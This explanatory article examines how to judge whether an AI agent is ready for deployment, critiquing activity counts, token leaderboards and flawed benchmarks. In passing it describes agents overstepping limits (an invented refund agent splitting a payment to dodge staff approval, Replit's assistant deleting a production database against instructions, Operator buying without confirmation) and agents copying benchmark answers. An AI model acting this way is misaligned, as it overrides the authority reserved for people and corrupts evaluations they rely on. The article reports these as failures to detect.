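# How to measure whether an AI agent is ready for deployment

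## What does it mean for an AI agent to be ready for deployment?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take several steps towards a goal. While a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can also look up the order and send the money back. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process insurance claims and trace faults in computer systems. Deploying an agent means putting it to work on real cases. An agent is ready for a job when there is good evidence that it will make good decisions, do little harm and stay within its authority on the cases it will face in that job.

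An agent's model takes in and produces only text, or sometimes images and sound. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies its instructions, its tools and its memory of earlier steps. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The scaffold passes the call to another program and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the task is finished, the agent hits a limit, or it hands the case to a person, which is called escalation.

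An imaginary retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent calls one tool to check who the customer is, another to find the order and a third to read the returns policy. It asks for a photo, refunds $40 through the payment system, and confirms by email. The retailer lets the agent refund up to $100 per order on its own, but it must ask a member of staff before refunding more.

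The agent's trajectory is the full record of what it saw, said and did on the request. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of things at the end. A booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, if an agent sends an email promising $40, the outcome is whether the $40 was paid.

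### From pilot to production

A pilot is a limited trial with real users or cases, while production is regular use, where the agent's actions have consequences. Good pilot results may not carry over to production, because at least four things change between the two.

One difference between a pilot and production is the mix of cases. The people who run a pilot tend to choose friendly users and tidy requests. In production, the agent also has to handle the January rush of returns, orders with missing records, and people who have learned which false stories it accepts.

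Volume matters because a rare fault may not occur until the agent has handled many requests. Suppose a fault affects one in 2,000 of the hypothetical refund agent's requests. A pilot of 1,000 requests has about a 61% chance of missing it (0.9995 to the power 1,000). In production, at 20,000 requests a month, the fault would occur about ten times monthly.

Supervision usually decreases after the pilot as well, because the same few people cannot read twenty times as many cases. During the pilot, the project team reads much of what the agent does and may quietly fix its mistakes, so some of the good results may be due to the team rather than the agent.

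A bad change in production can affect far more people than one in a trial with a few hundred users. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a week in March 2026 when Amazon's retail site went down several times, once for six hours, blocking checkout and account access for millions of customers. In internal documents, Amazon staff tied a "trend of incidents" to changes made with the help of generative AI. The company said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause. The outages therefore show the scale of disruption that is possible, but they are weak evidence against AI-written code.

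*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found 88% of its own AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread use. That figure comes from one company and covers AI projects of all kinds, not just agents.

### Why a model cannot be ready on its own

The same model can be ready for one job and unready for another. Suppose the model inside the invented refund agent misjudges one request in ten. If it only drafts replies, and staff read each one before it goes out, that error rate is a nuisance. But if it pays refunds without review and handles 20,000 requests a month, it will make about 2,000 wrong decisions a month. Without the $100 limit, a few of those could cost more than all the rest combined.

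Readiness is a property of the whole deployment, which includes the model, the scaffold, the agent's permissions, the tasks it will meet and the people who review its work. The scaffold matters because it determines, for instance, what happens when a payment request gets no answer, so Anthropic treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the model and scaffold together. The tasks matter because an agent that handles kettles well may know nothing useful about made-to-order sofas. The reviewers matter too. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that 80% accuracy doesn't by itself make an agent ready or unready, since much depends on whether anyone can identify the wrong 20% and send them to a person.

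Readiness also depends on how directly the agent deals with customers. A framework in Fortune (2026) sorts agents into direct, mediated and background types, each with its own risks and governance needs. The refund agent is direct because it deals with customers without an employee in between, so customers see its mistakes immediately.

Better models widen the range of jobs for which an agent can be ready, but readiness still depends on the rest of the arrangement. The retailer must still decide who may approve a $500 refund, however capable the model is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a highly capable system can also be unreliable, while a weaker one can be very reliable within a narrow range of work.

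### Three ways to be unready

Decision quality is how good the agent's choices are, given what it could know and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the retailer's policy lets whoever handles a return judge whether a coat shows wear. The refund agent accepts every coat, including one with mud on the hem in the customer's own photo. Each payment goes to the right person, once, for the right amount and under the limit. The agent has broken no rule and bypassed nobody, but its poor judgement costs the retailer money.

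Execution safety covers how often the agent's actions break rules or cause harm, and how severe that harm is. An agent can judge coats well and still act unsafely. Suppose the payment system is slow and returns a time-out message instead of a receipt, so the agent sends the $40 refund again. The refund was due, and the $80 total is within the agent's limit, but the customer has received twice the right amount.

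Bounded autonomy is freedom to act without approval within stated limits, with a duty to ask or stop at those limits. Suppose the retailer owes a customer $180 for a faulty coffee machine, an amount the agent should ask a member of staff to approve. If the agent instead sends two payments of $90, the customer receives the right amount, but the agent has made a decision that the retailer reserved for a person.

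The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convention. Splitting a payment to stay under a limit also breaks a rule, and a muddy coat does cost money. It works well enough to put rules about what may happen to money, data and systems under execution safety, and rules about who decides under bounded autonomy. Losses from a judgement the agent had the authority to make then fall under decision quality.

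These problems should be kept apart because they need different repairs. Mistakes about muddy coats need clearer instructions or a better model. Double payments need a check in the scaffold that looks for an earlier payment before sending another. To stop split payments, the retailer can have the payment software add up everything paid on an order, so that the limit no longer depends on the agent following it. Limiting an agent's authority also doesn't require dictating how it thinks. Lorica gives the example of the ride-hailing company Lyft, which sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people without prescribing every step its agents take.

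Real failures are harder to classify than the invented ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite three cases: a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These look like failures of decision quality, execution safety and bounded autonomy respectively. But Replit's assistant had instructions forbidding the deletion, so it also overstepped its authority.

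Researchers have studied some aspects of readiness much more than others. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025. Technical measures such as task success and speed appeared in 83% of them, safety and governance in 53%, human-centred measures such as trust and ease of use in 30%, and behaviour over time in only 5%. The lean towards technical measures is clear, but the percentages are rough, because the paper also reports technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry ones, which cannot average to 83%.

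### What teams with working agents do

Much of what outsiders know about agents in use comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the engineering teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and 6 in pilots. They also ran an online survey of people who build agents, which drew 306 valid responses. The main analysis keeps the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so the headline findings rest on far fewer answers, and the number varies between findings.

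| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person must intervene | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team uses no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 case studies |
| "Core technical performance", which includes reliability, ranks as the top priority | 38% | 29 survey answers |

The short runs were mostly deliberate. Nearly half of the agents (47%) ran at most four steps before needing a person, and research prototypes ran for longer. In the interviews, six teams described agents that could read systems but not change them. One of these agents diagnoses faults in a company's computer systems and writes bug reports, and engineers decide what to do about them. Three other teams kept their agents in sandboxes, isolated copies where a mistake cannot reach live systems. Pan and colleagues conclude that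 teams make agents reliable more through the design of the whole system than by improving the model, which fits the view that readiness is a property of the system. Some teams kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break workflows built around the old model's behavior.

The paper's abstract describes the 74% as depending primarily on human evaluation, but the survey question let respondents select every method they used. The figure therefore shows only that 74% had people checking outputs, while 52% used an AI model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, with plenty of overlap. The interviews better support the abstract's wording, because every team that used an AI judge paired it with human review.

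In this study, a benchmark is a curated set of tasks with expected answers. Fifteen of the 20 teams had none and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users. One reason is that regulated industries have little public data, so building a test set can take months of expert labelling. Another is that an agent customised for each client needs a different test each time. Some errors also surface late, so an insurance team might learn of a bad decision only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

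The survey provides only limited evidence that reliability is the top challenge. Its top category combines reliability with speed, computing resources and the ability to handle more users, and accounts for just 11 of 29 answers (38%). The interviews do support the finding, with teams describing gaps in their tests and more errors as tasks grew complex.

The study has other limits, most of which Pan and colleagues state. The interviewed teams were mainly in the Americas and took part only where company policy allowed it. The researchers distributed the survey through their professional networks and through events, several connected with Berkeley. Nobody audited the systems. The study also has no comparison group of agents that failed in production, so we cannot tell whether short runs and human review made these deployments succeed or are just what cautious teams do. Finally, it describes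 agents as they were in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, and the ten-step limit has probably loosened in many places.

Organisations' confidence in running agents without human review may not be rising as models improve. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two trade-press surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% either let some changes go into production on automated checks alone or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Company policy rarely changes that fast, so some of the drop may reflect different respondents.

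### The refund agent's dashboard

The invented refund agent has finished its pilot. It closed 1,000 requests and made 12,000 tool calls, an average of 12 per request. The retailer's managers have a dashboard that shows only those two totals, and they must decide whether to deploy the agent to all customers.

Very different pilots could produce that screen. In one, the agent judged nearly every claim correctly, paid each refund once, and asked staff about everything over $100. In another, it turned away dozens of customers with valid claims, paid some people twice, split large refunds into smaller ones to avoid asking staff, and left an employee to correct its mistakes each evening. A request counts as closed whether or not the agent handled it correctly, and a duplicate payment adds to the tool calls just as a useful one does. Adding a leaderboard of tokens, the small chunks of text that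 a model processes, would not distinguish the two pilots either.

If the retailer kept the trajectories, they contain most of the missing facts: what the customer claimed, what the agent looked up, what it paid and whether it asked first. Someone has to check the few others in person, such as whether the coat in the warehouse really has mud on it.

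## Why do activity counts say little about readiness?

The two totals on the invented retailer's dashboard are activity indicators, which count use or output but do not show whether the work was right. Companies like them mostly because they are easy to collect. Software logs every tool call and closed request automatically, but someone has to look into a refund to find out whether the customer was entitled to it.

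### What the common counts measure

| Indicator | What it measures | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | How much text the model processed, and very roughly what that cost | Useless work, including an agent going round in a loop |
| Tool calls | How often the agent used other software | Wrong or repeated calls, such as a second payment of one refund |
| Agents launched, or hours they ran | How much work people handed to agents | Runs that failed or that nobody used |
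| Tasks closed | How many cases the agent marked as finished | Wrong decisions, broken rules, customers who gave up |
| Hours saved, by self-report | How much time people believe they saved | Misjudged time, and time that colleagues later spend on corrections |

The length of unattended runs and the share of actions users approve automatically are also activity figures, but they relate mainly to human oversight.

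The number of tasks closed can rise when an agent makes more mistakes. This flaw is the easiest to overlook because tasks closed looks more like a measure of results than the other activity counts do. Suppose 1,000 customers each bring one request to the invented refund agent. If it decides every request correctly, the dashboard shows 1,000 tasks closed. If it instead wrongly rejects 100 valid claims, and 60 of those customers write again and get their money, the dashboard shows 1,060 closed, although the retailer still owes money to the other 40. At 12 tool calls per request, the number of tool calls also rises, from 12,000 to 12,720.

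When a customer returns after a wrong closure, the same problem counts twice. More generally, if N customers bring one request each, the agent gets a share e of the requests wrong, and a share r of the affected customers return once, the agent closes N × (1 + e × r) requests. A retailer that chose between two agents by this number would pick the worse one. Counting customers instead would stop rewarding rework, but both agents would then have a count of 1,000, and it still wouldn't show that 40 customers were unpaid.

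### The token leaderboards of 2026

In April 2026, news broke that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It counted the tokens that more than 85,000 employees used and listed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some kept agents working for hours to raise their numbers. People in the industry call this "tokenmaxxing".

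Engineers at several companies told *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, how they or their colleagues inflated their AI use. One at Microsoft asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, and had it build prototypes of features that the engineer then threw away. The engineer did this for fear of appearing to use too little AI, not to top the usage leaderboard. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend of about $170 a month across two coding tools, and some met it by asking for software unrelated to their jobs. Engineers at Meta said that the people at the top of its leaderboard were producing throwaway work, which was obvious from their prompt logs.

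Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. In May, staff were using an in-house agent tool called MeshClaw on needless tasks to raise their token counts, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Amazon had told employees that the counts would not affect their performance reviews. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several said they thought managers were watching anyway.

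Later that month Amazon closed KiroRank, a board that employees had built to rank activity on Kiro, the company's coding platform. Heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff the board had begun with good intentions but had added to costs. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he wrote. Amazon still tracks tokens to measure costs, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026).

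Meta's reasons are less clear. Claudeonomics went down within days of the first report. Gergely writes that Meta abolished it, perhaps because of the waste, but Meta told Munis that the employee had chosen to take it down. According to the notice on the board, it was taken down because its data had leaked outside the company. Meta also kept a separate official token dashboard for engineers.

These accounts come largely from unnamed employees, and the Amazon stories trace back to the Financial Times. They are good evidence that people inflated the counts, but nobody has published how much of the total was waste. Meta's bill is also uncertain. The 60 trillion tokens would cost about $300 million at the $5 per million tokens that Munis uses. Gergely estimates $900 million at list prices, but thinks Meta may have paid over $100 million after discounts.

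### Goodhart's law

The leaderboards are an example of Goodhart's law, which is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Before anyone ranked engineers by tokens, a high count probably meant that an engineer had a lot of work an agent could do, so it was some evidence of useful work. Once the leaderboard rewarded tokens alone, a high count could also come from an engineer who was worried about their rank and left an agent running on something pointless, the easiest way to use more tokens. Lines of code had the same problem decades ago. Jake Paul, an analyst, told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, in an interview about tokenmaxxing that IBM had judged its engineers by the lines they wrote and had got bloated software.

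A target does more damage to a measure when people can easily raise the number without doing the work, and activity counts are among the easiest measures to raise this way. Suppose the invented retailer pays its project team a bonus for every request the refund agent closes. The team could tell the agent to close any request when the customer takes more than an hour to send a photo. Customers would have to start again, and the team would earn another bonus when the agent closed the new request. People can game better measures too, which becomes a problem once a company tracks them after launch.

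### Hours saved and hours measured

People can misjudge how long their work took, so self-reported time savings can be wrong even in an anonymous survey, where few people have much reason to lie.

The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*), so a survey of them would have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

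The 19% figure is now out of date because the trial used AI tools from February to June 2025. METR began a second trial that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

METR does not trust these estimates either, and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. By late 2025 many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report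 how long each task took, so the measured hours are doubtful too.

People's impressions have some value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the second trial, estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help.

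Time saved is also different from value gained. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Boston Consulting Group surveyed nearly 12,000 workers, and 42% said regular AI use saved them about a day a week (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*). Half of the respondents said they were not putting the saved time into other strategic projects.

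The hypothetical retailer could assign requests at random to the agent or to staff, then record the total time each group of requests takes, including time spent on later complaints. This way, it would not need to rely on impressions.

### Spending and success at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents, gives both activity and outcome figures for the same agents, so the two can be compared. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

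Those numbers show that researchers hand a great deal of work to agents, but not how much of it succeeded. To measure success, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished a task without human help. From March to October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

The success rates by type of work are more useful to someone deciding where to deploy an agent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Total spending doesn't show this difference. If every attempt cost a hypothetical $50, a hundred attempts at either kind of work would cost $5,000, but the cost per completed task would be about $63 for monitoring and $200 for serving code.

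Outcome figures also have problems. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise since March could be due to researchers delegating more suitable tasks. In OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September, an AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on those tasks, the published success rates were too high. The same report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so a success rate means little without knowing how much help the agents received.

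The 79% figure also doesn't show what went wrong in the other 21% of cases. The agent may have raised a false alarm, which wastes a few minutes, or missed a fault that ruined a week of computing.

The spending figure is harder to interpret than the success rates. It can rise because researchers do more, because they switch to a more expensive model, or because a new model uses more tokens for the same job. In September, OpenAI described indicators such as the amount of code written as easy to gather but hard to interpret. It thought success rates could be more useful but complex to develop and validate.

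### What activity counts are good for

Activity counts answer some questions well, such as whether people use the agents at all. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median token output of active users in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 13 times higher in its legal department. These figures are a reasonable way to compare how fast the two departments took up the tools, but they don't show that the researchers' work improved four times as much as the legal department's.

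Counts also matter for budgets. Rogelberg reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee's AI spending at $1,500 a month.

A sudden change in a count can also reveal a fault. The e-commerce company Shopify uses a circuit breaker that cuts off an employee's access to AI tools when their token spending spikes within a day. Shopify's head of engineering told Gergely that this had caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in the company's own systems. If the invented refund agent went from 12 tool calls per request to 40 overnight, the retailer's engineers would know to look for a fault, such as a payment system that had stopped responding.

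The case for leaderboards is that they get people to learn. About 30% of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all, according to DORA, a research programme on software teams. In the DORA article *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) accepts that a leaderboard can push hesitant developers to experiment and can help a company find people with good methods to share, but still thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, is much keener. In a remark quoted by Roytburg, he says his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". That is one executive's estimate for one engineer, and a very good engineer may simply find more uses for an agent. Shopify's practice seems sounder, since its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are building.

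Finally, every error rate needs a count as its denominator. Conaway recommends tracking the cost per accepted change and the share of code that needs rework, and both require counting changes. The choice of count can greatly change the rate. Suppose the invented refund agent paid five customers twice during its pilot. That is 0.5% of its 1,000 requests, 1.25% of refunds if only 400 requests led to one, and about 0.04% of its 12,000 tool calls. The last figure would halve if the agent doubled its tool calls by adding useless ones, even though it still paid five customers twice. The retailer should divide by the number of refunds, because a double payment can happen only when the agent issues a refund.

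## Why is a high benchmark score not enough?

A benchmark score, unlike an activity count, depends on whether the agent's work was right. A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, and a program called a grader compares the agent's result on each task with the expected one. The score is the share of tasks the agent passes, often from a single run.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets a description of a real problem and the code from before it was fixed. The grader runs two groups of hidden tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the other checks that the change has not broken anything else. The agent must pass every test to pass the task, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

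Tau-bench (τ-bench), from Sierra, is closer to the invented refund agent's job. The agent being tested works in customer service for an airline or a shop, and another AI model plays the customer. It has a rulebook and tools for reading and changing a database of bookings or orders. After the conversation, the grader compares the database with the correct final state (*τ-Bench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark). The original release has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks (*Τ bench*, systems-analysis.ru).

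### From a score to one retailer's refunds

Suppose a vendor tells the invented retailer that its refund agent scored 90% on a customer-service benchmark. Before the managers can expect it to handle about 90% of their own requests correctly, they have to assume that:

- the grader marked the results correctly;
- the agent did the work, rather than finding or remembering the answers;
- the retailer will use the same model with the same scaffold;
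- its customers' requests resemble the benchmark's tasks;
- the grader checks everything the retailer cares about, including whether the agent broke a rule on the way to the right result;
- the agent would do as well on another run.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the score doesn't show how much harm the agent would do in the 10% of cases where it fails. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that pass rates cannot test such assumptions and that evaluators have to read logs of what the agent did. It cites web-browsing agents that found a benchmark's answers in a public dataset and copied them.

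The scaffold alone can make a large difference to a score. On the same 50 airline tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini model, set to high reasoning effort, scored 56% with a simple tool-calling scaffold (*TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard) and 18% with a general-purpose scaffold (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). The 56% comes from one run, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that companies often publish scores with very little information about the scaffold, prompts or tools, so two published scores may not be comparable.

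Real customers may also push harder than simulated ones. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Both models are old now, but a retailer choosing between them by score would have missed a costly difference.

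### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether SWE-bench's tests check what people want from code. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), and the changes came from five models and covered 95 of the 500 tasks. Most of the changes had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

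Some of those rejections reflect maintainers' differing tastes and inconsistency more than the quality of the code. To measure this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose a model passes the automated tests on 70% of tasks, and maintainers would accept its code on 34%. The raw gap is 36 points. Dividing 34% by 68% gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%, which narrows the gap to 20 points. The 70% needs no adjustment because all the human-written changes passed the tests. Across the five models, the adjustment reduced the average gap from about 35 points to 24.

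The adjustment is based on only 47 reviews, and METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty from this small sample. With 32 acceptances out of 47, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere between 54% and 80%. The average gap would be roughly 15 points with a baseline of 54% and 29 points with a baseline of 80%, so its size is uncertain, but it doesn't disappear.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other rejected changes broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, and the tests had missed these errors. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval, though METR warns that these estimates are unstable.

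METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after a review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The review was somewhat artificial too, because maintainers worked on old versions of the code without their usual automated checks. However, they ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI.

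The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Acceptance rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and today's models are much better. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, has said that even a two- to tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. Subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would therefore be a mistake. The more lasting lesson is that tests can check only part of what a reviewer looks for.

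### Faulty tasks

A benchmark's answer key can also contradict the benchmark's own rules. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tau-bench task by task. In one airline task, a customer's flight was delayed, but the customer did not want to change or cancel the booking. The rulebook allowed compensation for a delay only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key expected the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules.

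Based on that review, Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty. Kirgis and colleagues did their own check before they knew of the earlier one, and found 25 faulty tasks. The two lists share 20 tasks, but nine others appear on only one list, so deciding whether a task is faulty evidently takes some judgement.

The faults had a large effect on scores. GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the original airline tasks and 78.9% on the version that Cuadron and colleagues corrected. They also added missing details to the customers' instructions, so some of the gain may come from clearer tasks rather than fairer marking. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks in their check, the average chance of succeeding on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average below 2% on the removed tasks, which were in effect automatic failures.

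That is partly due to how they searched. They began with tasks that almost no agent passed, and used AI judges to check whether failed runs should have passed. This works well for finding faults that lower scores, but it can miss faults that raise them.

OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In February 2026 it reported an audit limited to 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI judged 59.4% of the audited tasks seriously flawed, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common fault was overly strict tests. One task's tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

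OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including its own, had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 could reproduce one of the fixes from a short hint. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

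The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving all the others gives only 70%, so at least ten points came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be deserved, since good code can happen to satisfy an overly strict test. But the engineers who reviewed the benchmark also found many tasks whose tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

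### What a wrong answer key does to accuracy and confidence

If a share f of the tasks is faulty, the measured accuracy is

(1 − f) × a + f × g

where a is the agent's accuracy on the sound tasks and g is the share of the faulty tasks that the grader passes.

Suppose the invented retailer writes 100 test cases and 40 have faulty answer keys, a smaller share than in tau-bench's airline set. The refund agent decides 80% of all the cases correctly. If it fails every case with a faulty key, it scores 0.6 × 80% = 48%. If it passes all of them, it scores 88%. Faulty keys can also reverse a ranking. Suppose they mark a refund as correct when the customer is not entitled to one. A more careless agent that is right on only 70% of the cases with correct keys, but grants a refund in the other 40, would score 82%, while the better agent could score as little as 48%.

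The same faults distort calibration, the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the refund agent says it is 80% sure and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but keys that fail 40% of its correct answers lower its score to 48% and make it look badly overconfident. Lenient keys can hide overconfidence. If the keys pass every answer on 40% of tasks, an agent that is right half the time but says it is 70% sure would score 0.6 × 50% + 40% = 70% and look perfectly calibrated.

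Rabanser and colleagues saw the first kind of distortion in tau-bench, where calibration improved noticeably once they left out the faulty tasks. The best calibration score of any agent (1 is perfect) is 0.74 on the leaderboard for all 50 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 0.93 on the leaderboard for the 26 sound tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. This matters if the retailer uses an agent's stated confidence to decide which refunds its staff should check. Staff waste time on unnecessary checks if an agent wrongly looks overconfident, but hidden overconfidence is worse because it lets wrong refunds through.

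### How current models score

Benchmark scores go out of date quickly, so a low score in an old paper is weak evidence of what agents can do now. The tau-bench paper reported that GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. The best agent on the 26 sound airline tasks now scores 83.1%. Tau-bench's maintainers have marked the original release as outdated, and in March 2026 they published a successor with corrected tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

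Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to real work. For FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, maintainers wrote 150 tasks and set out what they would require before accepting a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks in June. Several new models have come out since, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private company code, whose solutions are not on the public internet. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result there in September, at 38.8%, but there are only ten tasks, so the figure could have been very different with another selection.

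More recently, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. The tasks and standard came from one organisation, so the result may not carry over to a retailer. But it does show that even the highest scores available in late 2026 do not guarantee acceptable work for a particular employer.

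### Where benchmark scores help

Benchmarks are an easy way to narrow down a list of candidates. If a model does badly on customer-service tasks with a suitable scaffold, the retailer can probably skip it and test better ones. Cognition publishes a benchmark but doesn't base its final choice on scores. Its engineers use each new model for a real day of work and ask whether they would keep the code, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. "We trust no eval," says Silas Alberti, who worked on FrontierCode. The article is marketing for Anthropic's models, but the practice is sensible.

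Scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how often one will succeed in a particular job. If two models attempt the same tasks with the same scaffold, a strict grader will usually lower both scores, and the better model will still tend to come out ahead. The comparison is less reliable when one model has seen more of the answers in training. The benchmark should also match the job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Small gaps deserve little weight, especially on small benchmarks, since a lead of four percentage points on 50 tasks is a difference of only two tasks.

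Finally, a fixed set of tasks can show when a change has made an agent worse. Suppose the refund agent passes 180 of the retailer's 200 test cases, then only 160 after a model upgrade. Some answer keys may be wrong, but they were just as wrong before the upgrade, so the engineers should hold the upgrade back and read the trajectories of the new failures. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests even when nobody has changed the agent, because the databases and tools it uses also change.

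## How can the quality of an agent's decisions be measured?

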